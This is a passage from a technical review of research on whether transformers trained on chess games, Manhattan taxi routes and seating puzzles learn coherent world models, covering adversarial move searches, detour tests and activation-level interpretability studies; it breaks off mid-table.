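Ordinary games rarely reach the positions where a good model fails, so Balogh and Jelasity built an adversarial opponent to look for them. The opponent plays white and makes only legal moves. The model plays black and always chooses its most probable move. The model fails if it makes an illegal move or declares the game over too early.

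They compared five ways of choosing white's moves:

- Illegal-move search picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.
- The probe attack picks the move after which a board probe makes the largest error.
- The detour attack, from Vafa and colleagues, picks the legal move that the model considers least likely.
- Random play picks any legal move.
- Self-play picks the legal move that the model itself ranks highest, so it is hardly an attack at all.

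If $p(b\mid sa)$ is the probability the model gives to reply $b$ after white adds move $a$ to the history, illegal-move search plays

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in L(s)}\;\max_{b\notin L(sa)}\;p(b\mid sa).$$

It has to run the model on every legal white move, which makes it 10 to 20 times as expensive as the detour attack.

The 24 models in the main experiment all followed the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. One was trained for each combination of six data sets and four training objectives. Three of the data sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three were curated, and contained 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which the superhuman chess program Stockfish played white against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No game was longer than 150 moves, counting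 each player's turn as one move.

The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction. The second, the distribution objective, replaced the single correct token with an equal probability for every legal one, first over the squares with a movable piece and then over the squares that the chosen piece could reach. This teaches the rules much more directly, but whoever prepares the data must already know them. The other two objectives added a linear board probe to each of the first two and trained it jointly with the network, so training also rewarded the network for representing the board in a form the probe could read.

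### Legal moves and failed games

Models trained on the 10 million random games, the Stockfish games or the Lichess games made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on games they had not seen. Balogh and Jelasity then started 1,000 games against each model from ten-move openings in its training data. The table below shows the results for the next-token models. Its last column is for a variant of illegal-move search that maximizes the total probability of all illegal replies.

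| Training games | Legal moves on unseen games | Games failed against random play | Games failed against search (variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

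The Lichess model with the distribution objective had the highest legal-move rate, 99.98%, but it failed 91.4% of its games against random play and 95.1% against the search variant.

Small error rates add up over a game. A model that errs on 0.15% of its moves, independently each time, would fail about 10% of games in which it makes 70 moves. Most of the failure rates in the table are far higher, so the adversaries must be reaching positions where the models are much less reliable than usual.

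Game length also distorts the comparison between models. Against random play, the Lichess model's games lasted an average of 50 moves after the opening, probably because it won quickly, while games played by the model trained on 10 million random games lasted 107. Dividing failures by the number of moves each model made gives error rates of about 0.4% for the Lichess model and 1.3% for the other. The Lichess model still does better, but by a factor of three instead of six.

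Some of the failures are false endings, in which the model ends a game that isn't over under the rules. Under self-play, the Lichess model failed in 28.7% of its games, with false endings accounting for 21.2 percentage points and illegal moves for only 3.0. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules end them, usually just after a blunder, because the losing player resigns. A model that predicts an ending there is copying human behavior, so this error is poor evidence that it has lost track of the board. False endings also made up about half the successes of illegal-move search against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, but copying resignations can't explain those because no player resigned in the training games.

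### What happens after move 150

Many of the models, especially those trained on large data sets with the distribution objective, collapsed once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. This accounts for much of their poor record. The distribution model trained on 10 million random games failed 87.4% of its games against random play, but the reported illegal moves and false endings account for only 11.8 percentage points of that. Most of the remaining failures probably came after move 150.

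Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the models lack a representation of the board that is independent of game length. But the collapse may only reflect how GPT-2 marks each token's position in the sequence. It adds a learned vector for each position, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game. Past that point, the model adds essentially arbitrary vectors to its input, which could disrupt even a network that tracked the board perfectly.

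They also trained 24 LLaMA models, which encode position by rotating vectors instead of learning a separate vector for each place in the sequence. These models were also biased towards 150 moves, but they could still make legal moves afterwards, particularly with the distribution objective. So at least part of the GPT-2 collapse seems to come from how the network encodes position.

Apart from the collapse, the distribution objective looks better when judged by game length than by failure rate. With 10 million random games, illegal-move search needed an average of 81 moves to finish a game against the distribution model and 52 against the next-token model. With 500,000 random games, the distribution model had no such advantage.

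The LLaMA results also partly address the main limitation Balogh and Jelasity name, their use of a single architecture. The other patterns also appeared in the LLaMA models, which were generally less sound than the GPT-2 models. Illegal-move search succeeded against the next-token LLaMA model trained on Lichess games 65.9% of the time, versus 38–39% for its GPT-2 counterpart. However, both designs are transformers, and all 48 models are small by current standards.

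### Familiar openings and random ones

The GPT-2 model trained on Lichess games with next-token prediction looks fairly robust by these standards. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it looked robust only because it kept to familiar positions, since a model that predicts strong moves puts most of its probability on a few of them.

To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones that were not in the training set:

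| White's moves | Familiar 10-move opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move search | 38–39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random play | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Detour attack | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Probe attack | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Self-play | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

A longer opening brings the game closer to move 150, which may explain some of the later increases but can't explain the first one. The success rate of illegal-move search rose by 28 percentage points with the 20-move openings, which are only ten moves longer than the familiar ones.

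Random openings could also lead the model to imitate weak players. Karvonen's model estimated how strong the players were, and its win rate against a weak version of Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7% after 20 random moves. Adding a vector for "strong player" to its activations raised the win rate to 43.2%, so much of the fall came from imitating weak players rather than from confusion about the board. But weak players' recorded games contain no illegal moves, so imitation doesn't explain why Balogh and Jelasity's model began to break the rules.

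The detour attack was never more effective than random play against this chess model, which is surprising given how quickly detours made the championship Othello network fail. Unlikely moves take the game away from the training data, but they aren't chosen to reach positions where the model is about to make a mistake. A model could therefore withstand detours and still be far from sound.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, used a different method and found a similar gap between human and random games. They trained models of four architectures on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move. The largest models got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions exactly right in new human games, and 96.60% to 99.03% in random games of the same lengths. Every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training data, so unfamiliar tokens weren't the cause. Even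 with the correct board as their training target, the models learned an update rule that worked better on the positions humans reach, so it is unsurprising that models trained only on moves have the same weakness.

### A readable board that may go unused

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that most of their models don't use the board that a probe can read. As their first piece of evidence, they compare two gradients at the network's last activation vector, which feeds both the next-token output and the board probe. The gradients give the directions in which changing the vector would most affect the next-token loss and the probe's loss. If choosing a move relied on the same information as reading the board, the two directions should be related. They were almost perpendicular in every model, with average cosine distances between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means exactly perpendicular.

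This is weak evidence about the network as a whole, because it covers only the last layer. As with the Othello edits, no later layers remain to compute legal moves from the board. Karvonen's probes recovered the board most accurately at layer 12 of 16 in one model and layer 6 of 8 in the other. A network could use its board in the middle layers and rely on it little in the last.

The probe attack provides a better test. It made the probe's board less accurate, but it was usually a poor way to cause failures. Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal moves produced by this attack were legal on the board that the probe read at that moment, as they should be if the model was following a misread board. Only 19.3% of the illegal moves passed this check for the next-token Lichess model, and 14.4% did for the model trained on 10 million random games.

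So an incorrect board representation, at least as measured by the probe, doesn't explain most of the errors. The model may ignore its board representation, or it may represent the board correctly but make mistakes in working out which moves are legal. Attempts to move a piece that couldn't move, for instance because black had to answer a check, were among the most common errors. These could come from an incorrect board representation or from poorly learned rules. An attempt to move a piece from an empty square would be a clearer sign of an incorrect board representation.

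The third piece of evidence comes from adding the probe to the training objective, which raised its accuracy from 95.5% of squares to almost 100% for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games. Illegal-move search still beat that model in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without the joint probe. This is the clearest case in chess of a model that breaks the rules even though a probe can read the board from it almost perfectly.

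Joint training may help somewhat. After 60 random moves, the Lichess model trained with the probe failed less often against all five attacks than the one trained without it. The failure rate fell from 49.5% to 34.3% against random play, and from 86.4% to 79.7% against illegal-move search. Each model was trained only once, so the difference could be due to chance. The probe was also attached to the last layer, so training rewarded a board representation that may form too late to help choose a move. Attaching the probe to a middle layer would be a fairer test of whether a better board representation leads to better moves.

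These results don't overturn earlier claims that a network's internal board affects its predictions, because Balogh and Jelasity never edited a board. When Karvonen edited one, the model's moves changed largely as the new board required, and the Othello interventions are evidence of the same kind. But Karvonen's 92% success rate came from positions that no adversary had chosen. A model might use its board in ordinary positions and unreliable heuristics in strange ones, or combine the two everywhere. Editing a middle-layer board in positions where the adversary induces illegal moves would help distinguish these possibilities.

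*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a transformer that didn't have to track the board, because its input was the current position instead of the list of moves. The model was trained on more than 500 million positions to predict Stockfish's choice of move. Its moves were always legal on familiar kinds of position, and legal at least 96% of the time on most unfamiliar ones, such as shuffled starting positions. On contrived boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal. The comparison with Balogh and Jelasity's models is loose, because this model had 270 million parameters and faced no adversary. Still, the results suggest that a transformer can learn to apply the rules of chess to strange boards if it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from the moves.

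## Manhattan taxi routes: valid directions that fail under detours

A taxi is easier to track than a chess game because its position is a single street corner. But the rules are harder to learn, because each corner in Manhattan has its own exits, which a network must learn separately, while the rules of chess are the same all over the board. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi directions to see whether they would learn the street map. The models' directions were nearly always valid, but every model did badly on at least one test of whether it had learned a coherent map.

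### From taxi records to training data

The researchers took pickup and dropoff points from New York's public record of taxi rides from early 2014. They represented Manhattan as a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The typical intersection has two exits. Each exit is labeled with one of eight compass directions, such as N or SW, and no two exits from the same intersection share a label, so each direction leads to at most one next intersection.

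Each ride is a sequence made up of an origin token, a destination token, compass directions, and an end marker, in that order. The model receives neither coordinates nor the names of the intersections along the way. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination, because the end marker is valid only on arrival. There are almost 21 million such states.

Vafa and colleagues built three training sets, all limited to rides of fewer than 100 directions. They trained a small and a large transformer on each set and kept whichever did better on held-out rides:

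| Training set | How they made the routes | Rides | Tokens | Model kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | shortest route between the two ends of a real ride | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89 million parameters |
| Noisy shortest paths | the same, after adding random "traffic" to every street, with 50 versions of the traffic | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Random walks | 3 to 100 random turns from a random intersection | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters |

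The shortest-path model therefore differs from the random-walk model in size and amount of data as well as in the kind of route. The noisy model is a better comparison because it is the same size as the random-walk model and processed more tokens in total, with five passes through the data instead of one.

### Good directions

For origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and 94% of the noisy model's routes were shortest under one of the 50 versions of the traffic.

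Results on the standard checks were also excellent. The top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe on the last layer correctly identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

Without knowing the map, a model could still find many shortest routes between points it has never seen paired. Any stretch of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, so the 2.9 million training routes contain pieces of a great many other shortest routes, and the model could join these familiar pieces together.

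### What the scores mean for a driver

Vafa and colleagues then applied their compression and distinction metrics, counting a direction as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1%:

| Model | Legal top prediction | Probe finds intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
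| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and are heading for the same destination, the same directions should work for both. The shortest-path model's compression precision of 0.10 means that in nine cases out of ten, it accepted a route for one taxi and rejected it for the other, so the routes it accepted depended on how the taxi had reached the corner.

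Distinction measures whether a model recognizes that, for two taxis in different states, some routes are open to one driver and impossible for the other. The shortest-path model's recall of 0.20 means that it picked up a fifth of these differences. Its precision of 0.35 means that when it treated a route as open to only one driver, it was right about a third of the time. The random-walk model made almost no such mistakes.

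The two shortest-path models may score low partly because the test histories are unlike their training data. The researchers generated these histories with random walks, which wander in ways a shortest path never does. This is in addition to the problem with distinction recall on curated data.

The random-walk model's score of 0.50 is harder to excuse. In its training data, the next token depends only on the current corner, the destination and the number of turns already taken. The compression test compares pairs of histories that match on all three, so a perfect predictor of random walks would give identical probabilities after both histories and score 1.00.

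### Drawing the map behind the directions

To picture the map that a model's directions imply, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate 6,400 rides between random pairs of intersections and rebuilt a map from them. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Place all the real intersections on the map, with no streets.
2. Start a ride at its origin and read the next direction. If the map already has a street leaving that way, follow it.
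3. If it doesn't, but Manhattan has such a street, draw the real street and follow it.
4. If Manhattan has no such street either, invent one. It may lead to any intersection within half a mile, and the algorithm picks the one that lets the ride continue longest without another invention.
5. Abandon the ride if an intersection would need more than four streets, or if the ride ends anywhere except its destination.

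This reconstruction favours the model because the intersections are correct from the start, the algorithm draws a real street whenever one fits, and valid rides can produce only real streets. Even so, the random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. The algorithm abandoned 1,987 of the 6,400 rides. Allowing eight streets per intersection reduced that number to 1,491, but the map still made no sense.

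The map can exaggerate the model's errors, because a false street, once drawn, stays there and looks the same as a street that thousands of rides used. About 20% of the random-walk model's rides were invalid, so even rare mistakes could add many false streets to the map.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues took valid rides and changed one random direction in 20% of them. The map they rebuilt from these rides was much closer to the real one than the map rebuilt from the model's rides. The control may have been stricter than necessary, because when Beckmann and colleagues generated new rides with the same model, only 8.5% took a street that doesn't exist, though 19% failed to reach the destination.

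So the control shows that the model's errors are not like scattered typing mistakes, but it covers only one kind of error. After the altered direction, the rest of the ride is still correct for the taxi's true position, so a short invented street is often enough to repair it. A model with a perfect map could instead mistake its corner for one several blocks away. It would then keep giving directions that suit the wrong corner, and the algorithm would need a long, strange street to fit them. From the reconstruction alone, we can't distinguish this model from one with a bad map. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk model has the right map but mistakes its position, based on evidence from its activations that the next section examines.

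The random pairs also produced unusually long trips, with a median shortest route of 32 turns, versus 9 in the random-walk training data. Validity fell from above 95% on familiar kinds of trip to between 65% and 80% across the three models. Vafa and colleagues therefore reconstructed the maps again using trips like those in training, and the maps were still incoherent. But they used 50,000 rides, so even a small error rate could add many false streets.

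### Detours

An incoherent map might not matter to a passenger who always gets a good route. To find out whether it does, Vafa and colleagues forced detours on the rides, as they did with Othello games. The adversarial detours in the table are the legal directions that the model ranked lowest. The researchers allowed only detours from which the taxi could still reach its destination within the 100-turn limit. These are the shares of rides that remained valid:

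| Model | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
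| Random walks | adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

As with Othello, detours do more harm than the 1% column suggests. A typical shortest-path ride has just under 40 turns, so about two-thirds of rides contain no detour. The shortest-path model completed 69% of its rides, which suggests that it failed on nearly every ride with even one detour.

The random-walk model, by contrast, completed 93% of its rides even when half the turns were the ones it ranked lowest. Like the Othello network trained on random games, it was trained on data full of odd moves, so detours took it less far from its training data. A satnav this robust would still be useful, and it would be an overstatement to say that the model's route planning breaks down under detours in general.

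The model broke down when three turns in four were adversarial, but such rides also differ from normal ones in other ways. The lowest-ranked turn almost always leads away from the destination, so after 60 turns the typical taxi was still about 30 turns from its goal. Beckmann and colleagues ran 10,000 of these rides and found a somewhat higher success rate of 64%. An illegal turn ended 26% of the rides, and the model ended 11% in the wrong place.

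### What the scores depend on

The 1% threshold is arbitrary, and the scores move a lot when it changes. Vafa and colleagues tried four values. Each cell gives compression precision, distinction precision and distinction recall, in that order:

| Threshold | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08, 0.30, 0.16 | 0.04, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.16, 1.00, 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.10, 0.38, 0.18 | 0.08, 0.38, 0.26 | 0.46, 1.00, 1.00 |
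| 0.01% | 0.36, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.29, 0.35, 0.34 | 0.79, 1.00, 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.70, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.70, 0.48, 0.23 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.11 |

A lower threshold makes compression easier, because fewer directions fall below it after one history and above it after the other. If the threshold is too low, the model accepts nearly every direction, including those along streets that don't exist, and distinction recall falls sharply, as happened to the random-walk model with a threshold of one in a million.

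Vafa and colleagues conclude that none of the models has a coherent map at any threshold. This seems right for the two shortest-path models, since their distinction scores stay poor throughout. For the random-walk model, the conclusion depends largely on what counts as coherent. At a threshold of 0.01%, it scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both parts of distinction, which is difficult to reconcile with the paper's statement that the models are "very far from recovering the true street map".

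Other acceptance rules give similar results. One is to accept the most likely directions until their probabilities add up to 99.9%. Under this rule, the random-walk model scored 0.73 on compression and 1.00 on both parts of distinction, while the shortest-path model scored 0.31 on compression and 0.35 and 0.22 on the two parts of distinction.

Compression is also a very strict test, because a pair fails if even one direction falls below the threshold. If the 30 sampled continuations average 60 turns, each pair undergoes 1,800 checks. If violations were independent, a rate of one in every 2,600 checks would fail half the pairs. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 could therefore come from very rare disagreements.

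Those disagreements are much more common on long trips. Beckmann and colleagues took 60 pairs of 12-turn routes that met at the same corner and changed only the destination:

| Turns from the corner to the destination | Compression precision | Illegal turns per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 5–11 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 12–20 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 21–30 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 31–45 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
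| 46–60 | 0.40 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

The overall score of 0.50 thus averages short trips, where the model is nearly perfect, with long ones, where it does poorly. Most of its training rides connected places fairly close together. This pattern makes it less likely that the model never learned the streets. But the streets are the same wherever the passenger is going, so a model that had fully recovered the map would give legal directions on long trips too.

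A high compression score can also mislead. Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression precision of 0.40 for a smaller random-walk model early in training, when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets. The model accepted the same wrong continuations after both histories. Later in training, when almost half its rides stayed on real streets, the score was only 0.08. Compression is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring whether the directions are valid.

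The results for shortest paths held up when other researchers retrained the model. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, 2026) trained a transformer of the same design on the same routes for 30 passes through the data. It scored 0.11 on compression and 0.36 and 0.21 on distinction, and 69% of its rides still succeeded when detours occurred at a rate of 1%. These figures are all close to the originals. Their alternative training objectives helped only slightly, raising compression to 0.14 at best.

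For random walks, longer training looked more promising. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a network for six epochs instead of one, with as many layers as the original random-walk model but only 88 million parameters. With ordinary next-token training, it scored 0.65 on compression, up from 0.50, and completed 85% of rides with random detours at 75% of turns, up from 74%. However, they tested only pairs of places up to 50 turns apart, half the original limit.

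That choice seems to account for the better compression score. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the smaller model on the original test, it scored 0.52, the same as the large model. But the smaller model did handle detours better. With adversarial detours at 75% of turns, it completed 78% of rides, compared with 63% for the large model in the same set of tests.

### Language models and seating puzzles

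Vafa and colleagues also applied their metrics to general-purpose language models, using a puzzle about three people in three seats. Typical statements in the puzzle are "A sits in seat 1" and "B sits two seats away from C." The state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with all the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if it is true in at least one of those arrangements.

The researchers couldn't read token probabilities from these models, so they tested them by asking questions. To test compression, they gave a model two different lists of statements that left the same arrangements possible. After each list, they asked whether each of five further statements was possible, and the model failed if its two answers differed for any of them. To test distinction, they asked about statements that one list allowed and the other ruled out. The models could reason step by step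 before answering.

| Model | Solves full puzzle | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

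GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, yet it contradicted itself on 79% of the compression pairs. Part of the gap arises because the test accumulates errors across five questions. If the answers were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean that GPT-4 answered each question consistently about 73% of the time, which is still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements.

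The compression test can also be harder than a full puzzle, because it can leave several arrangements instead of one, and the model has to check a new statement against all of them. A mistake in that check would make the model fail the pair even if it had understood both lists. The test shows that these models were unreliable with partial information, but it can't show whether they tracked the wrong set of arrangements or reasoned badly about the right one.

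These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and there seem to be no published compression or distinction scores for their successors. The closest later tests measure related abilities. *RiddleBench* (2025) includes harder seating puzzles, which were difficult for every model it covered. A common failure was to seat the first few people correctly and then break an early constraint when seating someone later.

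*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a test closer to Vafa and colleagues' idea of validity. Models received contradictory statements about where objects lay on a fictional map, and succeeded if they detected the contradiction. GPT-4o succeeded 15% of the time, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o4-mini succeeded 91% and 99% of the time. Models trained to reason at length may therefore do much better on the seating test than GPT-4 did. However, detecting a contradiction within one list is easier than giving consistent answers after two different lists.

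## The taxi model and maze solvers examined from the inside

Beckmann and colleagues claim that the random-walk taxi model has a good map but sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on it. To test this, they searched the network's activations for the intersections, the streets and the taxi's current position, then edited those activations to see whether the directions the model gave changed.

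### Finding the intersections

The network has 48 layers and represents each token as a vector of 1,600 numbers. Beckmann and colleagues ran it on training rides and averaged the vectors it produced at each intersection. If $c_v$ is the average for intersection $v$ and $\bar c$ is the overall average, then

$$u_v = c_v-\bar c$$

is the direction in which the activations at $v$ differ from the usual ones. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was nearest to the current vector. At layer 18 this gave the right intersection 99.7% of the time, across about 200,000 positions from 4,000 new rides. A trained linear probe managed 98.1%. The averages are also harder to dismiss than a probe, because nobody tuned them to get the answer right.

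The directions also contain the layout of the city. A linear map from them predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections not used to fit it, with $R^2=0.988$, where 1 is perfect. This is less impressive than identifying the intersection, since the origin and the number of turns in each direction nearly fix the coordinates, much as they fix the room in the corridor. The same method reached an $R^2$ of about 0.5 on an untrained network.

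### Teleporting the taxi

A probe can read a board from a chess network that may not use it, so Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the taxi network uses these directions. They picked two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it, say north from $X$ and west from $T$. They let the taxi arrive at $X$ and then edited the activation vector $h$ at layer 11:

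$$h' = h-1.5\,u_X+1.5\,u_T.$$

If the network relies on this record of its position, it should now choose west. It did in 93.0% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8.0% when the edit used random intersections.

The researchers used those 200 scenes to choose the layer and strength of the edit, which could have inflated the result. But across all 24,877 suitable scenes, the edit still raised the average probability of the correct move from 10.0% to 56.9%. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections tested, it succeeded in more than half of the scenes.

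This is strong evidence that the network uses its position code, comparable to the evidence from board edits in Othello. However, every scene involves a single turn, one move from the destination and near the start of a ride, while the failures happen mostly on long trips.

### From intersections to streets

To have a street map, the network needs to represent the intersections, which turns are legal at each one, and where those turns lead.

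To read off the legal turns at each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues took the intersection's average vector at layer 31 and passed it to the network's output step, skipping the remaining layers. They counted a turn as legal if its probability was above 1%, and this gave the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections.

The researchers used two tests to check whether the network represents where each turn leads. In the steering test, they inserted the activation direction for one intersection into a short prompt otherwise filled with average activations, gave the network a move, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most in the next vector. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe per compass direction to predict, from the network's activations during an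 ordinary ride, where a move that way would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

The two tests can give conflicting results. In the smaller random-walk network that Teoh and colleagues trained, the street probes scored 81.9%, but the steering test put the correct intersection in the top five only 39.7% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the steering prompt is too artificial, because it supplies one past position while the network normally uses many. They may be right, but the evidence for streets is still less consistent across networks than the evidence for intersections.

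### Keeping track and choosing a turn

The network seems to update its position from recent positions rather than start from the origin and add up every turn since. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the position code from all earlier tokens cut the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the code for the latest past position raised accuracy to 60.0%, keeping the last six raised it to 91.7%, and keeping the last twenty raised it to 99.2%. Erasing the record of past moves instead had almost no effect.

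The network uses the current intersection to determine which turns are legal. To choose among them, it uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions in the activations that together encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a fixed bearing and let the network choose among legal moves, the taxi followed that bearing for the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18°.

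Removing the compass shows that following streets and reaching a destination are separate abilities. The share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of turns were still legal.

### Thousands of places in overlapping directions

A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and Manhattan has over 4,500 intersections, so some of their directions must overlap. They are packed more tightly than necessary, since 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among them. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48°. Researchers use the term superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

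Overlap makes it easier to confuse two places. Scale every intersection direction to length one, and write the activation vector, after subtracting the overall average, as $w\,u_T+r$. Here $u_T$ is the direction of the true intersection, $w$ is the strength of the position signal, and $r$ is everything else. A wrong intersection whose direction $u_W$ lies at an angle $\theta$ to $u_T$ then gives a reading of $w\cos\theta+r\cdot u_W$. It beats the true intersection's reading of $w$ if

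$$r\cdot u_W > w(1-\cos\theta).$$

At right angles, the other activity would have to be as strong as the position signal, but at 48° a third of that strength is enough. The required strength falls as the position signal weakens.

The network limits the damage by representing intersections that have the same legal turns with similar directions, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. If it confuses two such intersections, its next turn will still be legal. Manhattan's intersections have 104 different sets of legal turns. For 91% of intersections, the direction is closer to the average for its own set than to the average for any other. The pattern is clear, although each average includes the intersection being compared, which makes the test easier for small sets.

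This grouping is the next-token partition from the corridor, except that the network keeps the members of a group distinguishable. It seems to learn the groups before it learns to tell their members apart. Beckmann and colleagues retrained the smaller network and examined it during training. After 3,000 updates, it had learned the exact set of legal turns for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections could be reliably identified from its activations. After 300,000 updates, 99.6% could be identified.

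### How a faithful map produces illegal turns

The position signal weakens as the destination gets farther away, and the other activity grows with the number of moves. The worst case is a taxi that has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions make up only 0.1% of positions in rides like the training data, but 5.4% on the long trips that Vafa and colleagues used to rebuild the map. On those trips, they account for 57% of the rides that end in an illegal turn.

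Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 of these illegal turns by the state of the position code just before the mistake. They also tested a repair that removes all activity in the position code except the signal for the true intersection:

| State of the position code | Share of illegal turns | Illegal-turn probability removed by the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection that overlaps with the true one gives the strongest reading | 25% | 80% |
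| The true intersection gives the strongest reading, but others add support for illegal turns | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with little overlap gives the strongest reading | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop is also active | 16% | 74% |

In most of the remaining 6.5%, the network gave illegal turns a total probability below 0.1%, but random sampling picked one anyway.

Many slips are harmless. Typically, the wrong intersection has the same legal turns as the true one, and the network soon corrects itself using the recent past positions.

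This account also implies that a network can fail the compression test even when it correctly represents two routes as ending at the same intersection. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, both routes produced activations that identified the correct shared intersection, yet 94 of those pairs failed the test. The failures arose later, when the sampled continuations took the taxi into positions where the network's signal is weak.

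Similarly, a turn forced by a detour doesn't weaken the position signal noticeably more than a turn the network generates. The damage comes from repeated detours, which leave the taxi far from its goal late in the ride.

### What the repairs leave unexplained

If lost positions cause the failures, then telling the network where it is should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues tried this by adding the correct intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move:

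| Test | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Long trips without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed with adversarial detours at 75% of turns | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression precision | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The edit prevented about two-thirds of the illegal trips, but only a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. It may have been too weak to overcome the noise, so tracking errors could still explain the remaining failures. But the evidence that tracking errors cause the failures is much stronger for illegal turns on long trips than for the other two tests.

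The role of superposition is also less certain than that of tracking. Only the first two rows of the failure table, which cover about half of the illegal turns, are consistent with interference between overlapping intersections. In the third row, the position code has broken down so badly that Beckmann and colleagues don't attribute the failure to superposition. The repair requires the researcher to know the true intersection, and its success shows that the errors pass through the position code, but not what corrupted the code.

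Comparing the two random-walk networks gives some independent support for treating a network's map and its tracking of position separately. On long trips, the strongest reading was for the wrong intersection at 1.5% of steps in the large network and 0.6% in the smaller one. The smaller network also completed more rides with detours, even though teleportation worked for fewer of its intersections. It seems to drive better because it loses its place less often, not because it has a better map. It also trained for six times as many passes through the data, which may be why.

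### The shortest-path models have no such map

Vafa and colleagues' other two models did worse on nearly every behavioural test, and the new findings don't rescue them:

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
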